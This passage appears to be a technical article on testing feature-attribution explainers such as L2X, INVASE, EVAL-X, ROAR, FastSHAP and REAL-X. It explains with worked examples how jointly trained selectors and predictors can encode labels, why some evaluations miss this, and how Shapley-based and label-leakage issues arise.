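A predictor with no information about the image could match L2X's 11.4% on digits by always answering "one", since ones make up 11.35% of the MNIST test images.

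Jethani and colleagues took their 5,600 X-rays from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health. About half showed an enlarged heart and the rest were normal, so guessing would be right about half the time. With only 300 test images, chance alone can move a score by five or six points, and neither L2X nor INVASE did measurably better than guessing. Two radiologists also ranked four explainers on 50 of the X-rays by whether the highlighted regions were enough for a diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57, and INVASE third, with 2.85. The radiologists knew that the outline of the heart should matter, but an auditor of a less familiar system would lack such knowledge.

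INVASE's drop in accuracy on the digits is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues report that it trained poorly on images and selected much the same pixels for every digit. A fixed selection can't encode anything, so part of the drop may be EVAL-X's error. EVAL-X was trained on images in which a coin flip decided whether to show each of the 784 pixels. This leaves about 392 visible and almost never fewer than 340, so EVAL-X has to extrapolate when an explainer shows only a few. Jethani and colleagues' objection to post-hoc accuracy therefore applies to EVAL-X too. This doesn't clear L2X of encoding, since one background pixel can't identify a digit however good the predictor is. EVAL-X can also still be useful on sparse images, since accuracy for REAL-X, an explainer that the same team designed to avoid encoding, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

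EVAL-X is much less sensitive to omitted control-flow features. Puli and colleagues analyze an example with three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. The answer matches a 90% of the time when c is 1, and b 90% of the time when c is 0. An explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and always hides c. Its own predictor outputs the value of whichever coin it is shown and is right 90% of the time.

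EVAL-X's predictor has learned that a alone matches the answer only 70% of the time, because half the time a is irrelevant. Since 70% is still better than even, it predicts the value of a, just as the explainer's own predictor does. Both predictors are right 90% of the time, because the selector shows a only when a matters. The only sign of encoding is the EVAL-X predictor's lower confidence, with an average log-probability of −0.44 for the correct answer, compared with −0.33 for the explainer's own predictor.

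The same pattern appears in the synthetic data. On the first dataset, L2X left out the deciding feature for three-quarters of inputs, yet its accuracy under EVAL-X rose from 67.1% to 68.4%. On the third, INVASE left it out for 62% of inputs, and its accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 78.8%. An auditor who looked only for a large fall in accuracy would have passed both explainers.

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. This guarantee doesn't cover lower scores, and a limit on the number of features can make the maximum unreachable. If an explainer may show only one coin, the encoding explanation that hides c scores −0.44, which is higher than the −0.69 for a non-encoding explanation that always shows c. People can also game EVAL-X deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes highlights that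 encode a chosen label in ten tokens of a movie review, from which EVAL-X's predictor recovers the label with up to 83.7% accuracy.

### Why retraining can miss the fault

Another popular test trains a new network on altered inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, they blank out the pixels that an explanation ranks highest. They then train a new network from scratch and count a large loss of accuracy in the explanation's favor.

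There was a good reason to retrain the classifier on partly blanked images. Without retraining, blanking out a random 90% of each image cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar blanks rather than lost information.

Training a new predictor on only the selected features guards against unfamiliar inputs but not against encoding, because the selector's choices also shape the new training data. As Jethani and colleagues point out, the new predictor can learn the code just as the original one did. With L2X's digits, it would receive the same dots in the same places and could again score about 96%.

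ROAR removes the selected features instead of keeping them, so it fails in a different way. In the coin example, the explainer selects a when c is 1, so ROAR removes a and leaves b and c, which carry no information about the answer in that case. When c is 0, ROAR removes b, and the remaining features are equally uninformative, so the new network can only guess in both cases. ROAR scores an explanation higher when the new network does worse, and Puli and colleagues prove that this one gets the best possible score even though it never shows c.

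The same thing happened with photographs of cats and dogs. Each image combined two animal pictures with a patch of color, and the color determined which picture set the label. An explanation that showed the deciding picture but hid the color got a ROAR score of 0.69, the same as one that showed both. EVAL-X scored the explanation that hid the color lower, at −0.41 compared with −0.34, but it gave only −0.61 to an explanation that always showed the same animal picture and so could not reveal the label through its choice.

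ROAR can also undervalue a good explanation. If an explainer correctly marks the ears of every cat, blanking them out leaves two ear-shaped holes, and a retrained network could still recognize a cat from those holes. Its accuracy would then stay high, so the explanation would score poorly. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the blanked region alone can reveal the class and badly distort the score, and reports significant leakage of this kind for popular highlighting methods on real data.

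## What goes wrong when text rationales are trained cooperatively?

Readers can usually think of a reason a highlighted word might matter, so a code made of words is harder to spot than one made of background pixels. Researchers call the usual design for text cooperative because training rewards both the selector and the predictor when the prediction is accurate.

### Words that stand for a class

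In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) use the term "degeneration" for rationales that signal the class through trivial details such as punctuation or position. In their simplest example, the selector shows a text's first word if the label is negative and its last word if it is positive.

Yu and colleagues looked for the problem in the system that Lei and colleagues designed, using sentences about the appearance of beers. The selector was penalized for highlighting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. It tended to highlight colors, such as "yellow" in a negative review and "dark-brown/black color" in a positive one. Most descriptions of a beer's appearance start with its color, so a selector can divide the color words into two lists and use one for each verdict. With only the highlighted words, accuracy on held-out reviews was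 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a network given the full text. The gap would be explained by a code that fit only the training reviews, or by color words being real but weak evidence. Yu and colleagues call the highlights a clue, which seems about right.

Their remedy adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. If the selector is using a code, the real evidence is still among those words, and the complement predictor will do well. The selector therefore incurs a penalty unless the complement predictor's loss exceeds the ordinary predictor's by a margin h:

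penalty = max(predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0)

With h = 0.5, losses of 0.3 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.4, which disappears once the complement predictor's loss reaches 0.8.

Yu and colleagues also built a label-aware selector, which first classifies the full text and then chooses words with its own verdict as an extra input. They compared both selectors on full beer reviews, with 10% of the words highlighted:

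| Selector | Accuracy | Share of highlighted words that people had marked |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| The same, with a complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Label-aware | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Label-aware, with a complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The label-aware selector almost matched the 87.6% accuracy of a network given the whole review, but its highlights became much worse. An auditor who chose between these systems by accuracy would have picked the one with the worst highlights. The complement predictor restored most of the lost highlight quality but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

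The complement predictor did less for Lei and colleagues' design on the short reviews about appearance. With about eight words selected, a network could still predict the sentiment from the unselected words 74.6% of the time, and adding the complement predictor lowered this only to 73.2%. Two evaluators who read only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 58.0% for the label-aware selector with a complement predictor.

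*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also points out a way around the remedy. A selector can highlight all the real evidence and add the text's first word for a positive verdict, or its first two words for a negative one. The complement predictor then fails, as it is supposed to, and the highlight looks more convincing than before, but the predictor can still ignore the evidence and read the verdict from the extra words.

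### A correlation that the data do not contain

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces degeneration to a sampling bias. The predictor learns about a word only from the examples where the selector highlights it, so a false correlation can arise even in a dataset that has no misleading correlations of its own.

Suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain a period, so its presence doesn't indicate whether a review is positive. If the selector happens to highlight the period in 300 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, 75% of the highlighted periods come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to treat a highlighted period as a sign of a positive review, and further training strengthens the code, as it did with the ones and sevens. Liu and colleagues show a positive beer review in which Lei and colleagues' system highlighted only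 a period, though they admit they cherry-picked the example.

Their fix adds a second selector, the attacker, which learns to pick words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats periods as praise, the attacker can simply select a period in a negative review, where real praise is harder to find. The predictor is then trained to give each label a 50% probability whenever it receives the attacker's selection.

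Suppose the code is complete, so the selector highlights the period in all 1,000 positive reviews and never in negative ones. Without the attacker, the predictor would be 100% confident that a period means "positive". If the attacker highlights the period in all 1,000 negative reviews, those examples count as half positive and half negative, and the best estimate falls to (1,000 + 500)/2,000, or 75%. Now suppose that "superb" appears in all the positive reviews and in 200 negative ones. The best estimate for "superb" is (1,000 + 100)/1,200, or 92%, so the selector scores better by highlighting it than by highlighting the period. Without the attacker, "superb" would also have reached 100%, so the selector would have scored no better by choosing it over the period.

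To show that the bias exists, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on the selected text reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same selected text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorized the training examples, and the second had never trained on selected text.

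The attacks are more persuasive. Against the ordinary system, the attacker succeeded at a high rate, so the predictor was relying on patterns that also occur in reviews with the opposite label. After the fix, the attacker succeeded about half the time, as random guessing would. The highlights also agreed better with the words people had marked, as measured by F1, which is high only if the selector finds most of the marked words and picks few others. F1 rose in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points, and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel reviews about service. Liu and colleagues used one random seed for all the text experiments, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

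On the hotel reviews, the ordinary system predicted the label correctly 97.5% of the time, even though people had marked only about a third of the words it highlighted. Liu and colleagues present these systems as explaining a dataset rather than a particular network, but their argument also applies when the labels are an audited network's outputs, as in L2X.

### Interlocking

Cooperative training can also settle on poor highlights without any code. The same four researchers who described degeneration explain how in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). They imagine a text with two sentences, of which the first is better evidence, and a selector that by bad luck starts out showing the second. The predictor receives only second sentences, so it learns to use those and learns nothing about first ones. If the selector then tries a first sentence, the predictor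 does badly, and the update pushes the selector back to the second. The predictor gets still more practice on second sentences, and each network keeps the other where it is. The researchers call this interlocking, and illustrate it with losses like these:

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

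The lowest loss is 1. But in the bottom right corner the loss is 2, and it rises to 10 if only the selector changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes.

Switching gradually from sentence 2 to sentence 1 doesn't help. If the selector shows sentence 1 with probability p, and sentence 2 otherwise, the average loss is 2 + 8p with the predictor trained on sentence 2 and 20 − 19p with the predictor trained on sentence 1. Even with the better predictor at every step, the loss climbs from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3 before it falls to 1 at p = 1. Training that starts at p = 0 and follows the slope downhill will therefore never reach p = 1.

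The researchers prove that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight-line function of the selector's probabilities. The loss with the best available predictor is the lowest of these lines at each point, so its graph can bulge upward but never sag. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice. The bulge can be small, and it would disappear if one predictor handled both sentences as well as the two specialists do. The loss would then be 2 − p, which falls all the way to the right answer. Interlocking therefore depends on a predictor that has learned little from the evidence it rarely receives.

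To provoke the problem, the researchers trained a predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, then trained the whole system to rate the beer's palate. The first sentence usually describes appearance, and it contained the words relevant to palate in only 0.2% of the test reviews. When the predictor's initial training lasted 10 passes through the data, Lei and colleagues' design later highlighted the first sentence in 63.9% of reviews. When it lasted 20 passes, the design highlighted the first sentence in all of them.

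A second experiment added a comma or a period to the start of each review, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. The selector again highlighted the first sentence in every palate review, and almost every highlight was wrong. Accuracy was still 82.0%, only slightly below the 83.8% on unaltered reviews.

Their own system, A2R, adds a predictor that reads the whole review, weighting each part by how strongly the selector favors it, so it can learn even from sentences the selector seldom picks. The selector trains on this new predictor's loss, plus a penalty when the two predictors disagree. In the punctuation experiment, A2R cut the share of first sentences picked from 100% to 29.6%. It also raised F1 on ordinary palate reviews from 51.0 to 58.0. But after 20 passes on first sentences, it still picked the first sentence 97% of the time for palate. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization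 for Text Classification* (2022) notes that A2R isn't guaranteed to avoid interlocking.

*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) argues that earlier fixes only reduce the problem. Its method, GenSPP, keeps a population of selectors. It freezes each selector and trains a new predictor for it from scratch, so no selector is paired with a predictor fitted to an earlier one. It scores each pair on accuracy and on how short and connected the highlights are, then combines and randomly alters the best selectors to produce the next generation. On social media posts labeled for hate speech, GenSPP's highlights reached an F1 of 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best rival, but its classifications were worse (69.7 against 73.9). A run took about 78 minutes instead of 4.

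A new predictor breaks interlocking, but it can still learn a code, and GenSPP's results suggest that some did. The method learned to highlight nothing in posts without hate speech. Ruggeri and Signorelli count this as an advantage over systems that must highlight a preset share of every text. *Learn from A Rationalist* still encouraged a preset share with a penalty in 2026. The predictor can infer the answer from a blank rationale, even though leaving a post blank is sensible in a way when it has no hateful words to mark. Under the condition for leak-free selection that Oosterhuis and colleagues derive, a selector would have to leave every post blank with the same probability, regardless of its content.

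The results on artificial test data are a stronger hint. Each string of 20 letters contained one of three patterns (aba, baa or abc) and fragments of the others, so identifying the class should require all three letters of the pattern. GenSPP scored 99.0 on classification while selecting an average of 2.3 letters per string. If the strings work as designed, the rest of the information about the class must have come from which letters were selected.

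### What readers take a highlight to mean

Researchers often call a rationale faithful because the predictor saw nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, accept that this can be true but argue that it isn't enough, because people also attribute a purpose to the highlighted text. They may take it for a summary made before any decision, or for evidence gathered afterwards to support one. But a selector that has read the whole text can reach a verdict first and then choose words that lead the predictor to the same verdict. In that case, the highlighted text is neither a summary made before a decision nor evidence for a decision that the reader knows about.

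In one of their examples, a reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The system wrongly calls the review negative. Suppose "Iran" is a strong sign of a negative review in the training data, and the selector has learned to choose the kinds of words people mark as reasons, which would rarely include a country's name. The selector can decide from "Iran" that the review is negative, then pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight is faithful in the technical sense, because the predictor did rely on "disappointed". But a reader would conclude that the system had made an innocent mistake about that word, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the verdict.

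Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights reveal the verdict in ways readers wouldn't expect. They gave a network only the positions of the highlighted words. On IMDB movie reviews, it predicted the verdicts of Lei and colleagues' design 69.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On news articles with four topics, it was right 41.4% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. For FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%. Some of this accuracy could be harmless. If reviewers tend to leave their complaints until the end, a selector that only picks out relevant words will highlight later words in negative reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions.

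Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains little unless people also understand how the selector chose it. To test this, they replaced single words in one-sentence movie reviews with near-synonyms, such as "film" for "movie", and kept only the replacements that left the predicted label unchanged. The rationale changed in 22.6% of cases for a selector trained with Lei and colleagues' method and in 33.5% for a more accurate one trained with a softened selection of words. For the more accurate system, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

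Graduate students in machine learning then saw ten examples of a system's choices and tried to pick its real rationales from pairs of candidates. They got 45 of 80 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. These readers could not have told an odd choice of words from a normal one, though ten examples is not much to learn from, and a selector can be unpredictable without using a code.

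Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order to predict, select, verify. The predictor reads the full text and gives a verdict. The selector then picks words, and the system accepts them only if the predictor gives the same verdict from those words alone. The predictor also trains on texts with random highlights so that it is used to such inputs. The selector can no longer cause the verdict, so readers can safely take the highlight as evidence that supports the verdict, but not as its cause. A predictor that called the film review negative because of "Iran" might well call "disappointed" negative too, so highlighting "disappointed" would pass the check even though it misleads readers about the cause.

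## Do explainers trained to predict Shapley values avoid the problem?

Training an explainer to predict Shapley values prevents it from developing a private code with the network that scores it. L2X, INVASE and cooperative text rationales can develop such codes because they train the two networks together. Shapley values are determined by the audited network's outputs, so the explainer can't change its targets. Its predictions can still be inaccurate, however, and even exact Shapley values can mislead.

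### Sharing credit among three words

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a restaurant review is positive, and only the words "not", "amazing" and "friendly" in the review affect its estimate. Let the value function v(S) be the network's expected output when only the words in the set S are visible.

| Visible words | Expected probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| not | 40% |
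| amazing | 80% |
| friendly | 60% |
| not, amazing | 20% |
| not, friendly | 50% |
| amazing, friendly | 90% |
| all three | 30% |

A word's Shapley value is the change it makes when revealed, averaged over the six possible orders. "Friendly" adds 10 points in every order. "Not" subtracts 10 points if "amazing" is hidden and 60 if it is visible. Each case covers three of the six orders, so "not" gets −35. "Amazing" adds 30 points if "not" is hidden and subtracts 20 if it is visible, so it gets +5. The three values add up to −20, the difference between 30% with every word visible and 50% with none.

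In this review, "amazing" counts against a positive verdict, since hiding it alone would raise the output from 30% to 50%. Its Shapley value is still +5 because half of the orders reveal it before "not".

For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. Three words have eight possible sets, and each further feature doubles the number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. The problem is also NP-hard in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, so a fast exact method for every value function is very unlikely to exist. Even a single v(S) can be expensive, because it is an average over what the hidden features might have been.

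### Training without the answers

A network could learn to predict Shapley values from a large set of worked examples, but producing those examples would require the calculation that developers want to avoid. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to train the explainer without such examples.

Explainers trained to predict Shapley values begin with a surrogate for the audited network. The training program hides a random set of features in each input and adjusts the surrogate until its output resembles the audited network's output on the complete input. The surrogate doesn't receive the hidden values, so its error is lowest when it outputs the audited network's average output over all inputs that share the visible ones. That average is v(S), where S is the set of visible features, and the trained surrogate can estimate it in one forward pass.

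The explainer's training relies on another way to define Shapley values, as the solution to a fitting problem. Choose credits that add up to v(all) − v(none) and minimize the weighted average of

( v(S) − v(none) − sum of the credits in S )²

over all sets S that are neither empty nor complete. A set of k features gets a weight proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], which favors very small and very large sets. With three features, all six sets have the same weight. In the review, the credits −35, +5 and +10 fit two of the sets exactly and miss the other four by 25 points each, for a total squared error of 2,500. The credits −30, +5 and +5 also add up to −20, but their total is 2,600.

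At each step, FastSHAP's training program draws an input, a class and a random set S, gets v(S) from the surrogate, and adjusts the explainer to reduce this squared error. It never needs a known Shapley value. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible explainer outputs exact Shapley values, given enough data and a flexible enough network. But an auditor can't tell from the final training loss how close a real explainer came, because when features interact, as "not" and "amazing" do, even the exact values leave some error, and nobody knows in advance how much.

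The explainer's raw outputs usually don't add up to the required total, so FastSHAP can divide the gap equally among the features. Suppose it outputs −30, +8 and +14 for the review. These add up to −8 instead of −20, so each value drops by 4, giving −34, +4 and +10. The total squared distance from the true values falls from 50 to 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the estimates further from the true values. The corrected estimates can still be wrong, since credits of +50, −50 and −20 also add up to −20.

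In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) train explainers on noisy estimates of Shapley values that take little compute to produce. This works surprisingly well because a network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average of the estimates, where random errors tend to cancel out.

### Speed and accuracy against KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP solves the same fitting problem from scratch for every input, using a sample of the possible sets. On census, news and bankruptcy data, it needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to get as close to the true values as FastSHAP did in one pass. The best sampling method that Jethani and colleagues tried needed only 200 to 500, so comparing FastSHAP with that method is a fairer measure of its advantage.

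FastSHAP explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in about 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took more than seven and a half hours. But training FastSHAP took eleven and a half hours, so it saves time only after about 1,500 images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, it saves time after about 135.

Nobody could compute true Shapley values for the images, so Jethani and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked regions and measured how often a separate network still gave the audited network's original label. That network had been trained on randomly masked images, as in EVAL-X. On CIFAR-10, agreement averaged 0.42 for FastSHAP, where lower is better, and 0.54 for a slower method, a version of KernelSHAP that used the same surrogate. When they kept only the highest-ranked regions, KernelSHAP did better, with 0.86 against FastSHAP's 0.78. FastSHAP's rankings are therefore useful, but they differ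 from KernelSHAP's.

### Why a private code can't form

When a selector and predictor train jointly, the selector can highlight the same background pixel in every image of a seven, because the predictor learns that this pixel means "seven". FastSHAP's surrogate trains only on random sets of features and finishes training before the explainer starts. If the explainer gave all the credit for a seven to a background pixel, no network would learn to decode it, and the training loss would rise because revealing that pixel barely changes the surrogate's output, v.

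Shapley values also give credit to control-flow features, which jointly trained explainers tend to leave out. In the example with three coins, c determined whether the answer usually matched a or b, and the jointly trained explainer always hid it. Suppose a network outputs the correct probability that the answer is 1, and the coins show a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The output rises from 50% with no coins visible to 90% with all three visible. The Shapley values are +30 percentage points for a, −10 for b and +20 for c. If a and b both show 1, c gets zero, which is reasonable because the output is then 90% whatever c shows.

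### Errors that the user can't see

These guarantees apply to a perfectly trained explainer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example of a real explainer's error, on a pizza review that a language model had classified as negative. A slow, accurate method identified the phrase "not amazing" as a reason for the classification, but the trained explainer missed it.

They propose two ways to find such cases. One is to train the explainer 20 times from different random starting points and distrust explanations that vary between the copies. The other is to train an extra network to predict how far each explanation will be from a sampled Shapley estimate. Either method can rank inputs by how reliable their explanations are likely to be.

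| Data | Average squared error, all inputs | Upper limit for the half rated most reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (article shares) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The ranking helps a great deal on Adult and Toxigen but much less on News. Disagreement among copies also cannot reveal a mistake that all 20 explainers share.

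For the inputs rated least reliable, the method runs a sampling estimate and mixes it with the trained explanation:

λ × trained explanation + (1 − λ) × sampled explanation

If the true credit is 10, the trained explainer outputs 14 and sampling gives 8, then mixing the two with a weight of λ = 1/3 on the trained output gives the right answer. The true credit is unknown in practice, so the researchers use a second set of sampled estimates to choose λ for each group of inputs with similar uncertainty. On News and Toxigen, replacing the trained explanations with sampled ones increased the error, because the sampled ones were worse on average, while mixing the two reduced it. On Yelp, correcting the least reliable 20% of explanations gave the worst 4% a higher rank correlation than the worst 10% had before. But each correction takes many runs of the audited network, such as 1,201 for a text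 of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 12 sampled orders.

More recent work also finds substantial errors. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trained an explainer for text classifiers and compared its output with Shapley values estimated from more samples. The rank correlation was about 0.6 on Yelp reviews and 0.42 on MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. Yet the explainer had the lowest squared error of all the approximations tested. An explainer can apparently get each word's credit roughly right and still rank the words poorly, which matters to an auditor who looks only at the top few.

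Credits that add up exactly can also be unfaithful. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of heartbeat recordings by crediting named parts of each beat. Its slow method takes 17.9 seconds per beat, and a single-pass network trained with FastSHAP's loss is about 1,000 times faster. The credits add up exactly in both, but faithfulness fell from 0.872 for the slow method to 0.556 for the fast one. Faithfulness here is the rank correlation between a part's credit and the change in output when a realistic substitute replaces that part. The paper describes the fast version as tracking the slow one on real data, which seems too favorable.

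Accuracy also depends on how the value function treats hidden features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for eight definitions of the Shapley value on financial and medical data. When hidden features were set to zero, the trained explainer's top feature matched KernelSHAP's 90% of the time. The match fell to 63% for the conditional definition, which estimates hidden features from the visible ones, and to 53% for a counterfactual definition, which fills them in from altered inputs that produce a different output. FastSHAP's surrogate uses the conditional definition by default, but approximates it differently than this study did.

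In the same study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with and without explanations. Over 3,735 reviews, no definition reliably made decisions more accurate. The conditional and counterfactual explanations raised reviewers' confidence the most, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by 1.58 and 1.55. These were the two definitions that the trained explainers reproduced worst. The study can't show that the errors caused the extra confidence, but that confidence didn't depend on whether the top feature was correct.

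### Whose Shapley values?

FastSHAP's credits describe the surrogate, so they apply to the audited network only as far as the surrogate imitates it. Even with a perfect surrogate, FastSHAP can credit a feature that the audited network ignores, because the surrogate estimates hidden features from the visible ones. Jethani and colleagues accept this and say that their default explanations reflect the information each feature carries rather than how the model's formula uses it. An auditor who needs to know how the formula uses each feature can choose another value function. On bank marketing data, FastSHAP was about as accurate with two alternatives that give altered inputs directly to the audited network as it was with the surrogate.

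Imperfect surrogates add a further error. Beechey and Şimşek measured it in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough for exact calculation. Explainers trained on a learned value function were less accurate than those trained on the exact one. Beechey and Şimşek warn that a low training loss only indicates that the explainer has learned to explain the approximations.

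They fix this by dropping the learned value function. At each training step, they draw one real game state that shares the visible features and use the player's actual output for that state. A single draw is noisy but correct on average, and the resulting explainer was as accurate as one trained on exact values, in half the total training time. This was practical because the game has only 53 states. It would be hard to do for an image classifier, because an auditor would rarely find another photograph that matches half the pixels of the first.

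Comparing a surrogate with the original network on complete inputs is easy, but it leaves most of the problem untested. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) found that both networks scored 0.997 out of 1 at detecting a heart condition. This doesn't show that they would agree on partial inputs, which determine how Shapley values divide credit among the input features.

### When the explanation shows only one side

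An explanation can also make a class look too likely without containing any error or code. Suppose that half of all patients return to the hospital within a month, and a patient's notes contain two independent clues. One is nine times as common among patients who return as among those who don't, and the other is one-ninth as common. Multiplying the even starting odds by 9 and by 1/9 leaves them even, so the correct probability is 50%. If the explanation shows only the first clue, the odds appear to be 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

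Exact Shapley values for the class "returns" are +40 points for the first clue and −40 for the second, so a display of the top-ranked feature would show only the first clue. For the class "doesn't return", the signs are reversed and the display would show only the second clue, making that class look 90% likely instead. The explanation supports whichever class the user asks about. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage. In their example, a discharge note says a patient "denies chest pain". Leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

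The cause is that LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP are class-dependent, meaning they produce a different set of credits for each class. If the user asks for an explanation of the true label, the top-ranked features can predict that label better on average than the complete input does, which is impossible for a method that uses only the input. Explaining the network's predicted class instead prevents this, because the prediction comes from the input. Even so, the explanation can make the predicted class look too likely for individual patients.

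Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods, which consider the probabilities of all the classes together. Their SHAP-KL calculates Shapley values with

v(S) = − Σ p(y | x) log [ p(y | x) / p(y | visible features) ]

where the sum runs over the classes y. This is zero when the visible features give the same probabilities as the complete input, and negative otherwise. In the example, v is 0 with neither clue visible, −0.51 with one, and 0 with both. Each clue therefore lowers the value by 0.51 if revealed first and raises it by 0.51 if revealed second, so both get zero. This removes the bias toward the requested class, but at a price: an auditor would see two zeros and might not realize that two strong clues had canceled each other out.

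The experiments covered ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When the true label was the class being explained, the top-ranked features from many class-dependent methods predicted it better than the complete input did. Those from SHAP-KL and its single-pass version, FastSHAP-KL, generally did not. They did slightly better than the complete input in two cases, which must come from errors in the surrogate used for scoring, since the theory rules out leakage for these two methods. The margin was larger for the class-dependent methods, so scoring errors probably don't explain all of it.

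The results with the predicted class were mixed. The scores below are the average log-probability of the true label as more of the top-ranked features become visible, so values closer to zero are better. SHAP-S is the class-dependent counterpart of SHAP-KL.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
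| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

The distribution-aware versions did better on the heart recordings and photographs, and slightly worse on the notes. The notes are a weak test because giving both outcomes equal probability would score −0.69, which leaves little room for any method to do better. The difference was much larger on CIFAR-10, where SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461.

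Class-dependent explanations are still the right choice for some questions. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants to know which parts of molecules help them stop bacteria from growing. The chemist requests the same class for every molecule. An auditor could likewise request the class "default" for every loan application, so that the choice of class gives no information about the individual applicant. The auditor would need to see both the negative and the positive credits, because a list of only the reasons to expect default would make every applicant look risky.

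## Can encoding be detected or prevented?

Jethani and colleagues designed the explainer REAL-X to avoid encoding. Like FastSHAP, it tries to do this by never training the network that scores the explanations on the explanations themselves. Its selector is trained much like INVASE's, but its predictor is trained like EVAL-X's, on inputs with randomly hidden features.

### A predictor that never trains on the selections

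REAL-X selected the control-flow feature for every input in all three synthetic datasets. BASE-X, the jointly trained comparison, selected it for only 35.0%, 24.5% and 27.2% of inputs. On handwritten digits, accuracy under EVAL-X was 86.7% for REAL-X and 56.9% for BASE-X. Both use the same optimization method, so the improvement comes from how the predictor trains. Radiologists ranked REAL-X's chest X-ray highlights 1.08 out of 4 on average, and BASE-X's 2.29.

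EVAL-X is a lenient test of REAL-X, because REAL-X's selector trains against a predictor built the same way as EVAL-X's. Two such predictors should do about equally well on selections that don't exploit either one's errors, so the drop from 93.8% to 86.7% probably means that the selector has learned to exploit some errors peculiar to its own predictor.

REAL-X also selects more irrelevant features than INVASE. They made up 10.7%, 6.3% and 2.6% of its selections on the three datasets, compared with 1.3%, 3.1% and 1.1% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to work with random selections. The share of irrelevant features varies a lot between studies. On the first dataset, Ellinson and colleagues measured 15% for REAL-X, and Oosterhuis and colleagues measured 41.9%.

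Jethani and colleagues overstate the case when they say that REAL-X's predictor can't predict accurately from selections that omit control-flow features. In the example with three coins, where c decides whether a or b matters, an explainer limited to one coin scores better by leaving out c, even when the predictor wasn't trained on the explainer's selections. Puli and colleagues trained REAL-X under such a limit. On simulated data, it produced the encoding explanation for at least 80% of inputs. On their composite cat and dog images, it always did so, showing the animal picture that set the label but not the color that determined which picture that was. Oosterhuis and colleagues found that REAL-X's errors on their ten-feature problem were lower than any explainer can achieve without encoding.

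A predictor that never sees the selections can't learn an arbitrary code. But a selector that has read the whole input can still pick whatever evidence will lead that predictor to the right answer. In a negative review, for example, it can pick the word "terrible" even when that word describes the reviewer's day.

### Measuring what the choice reveals

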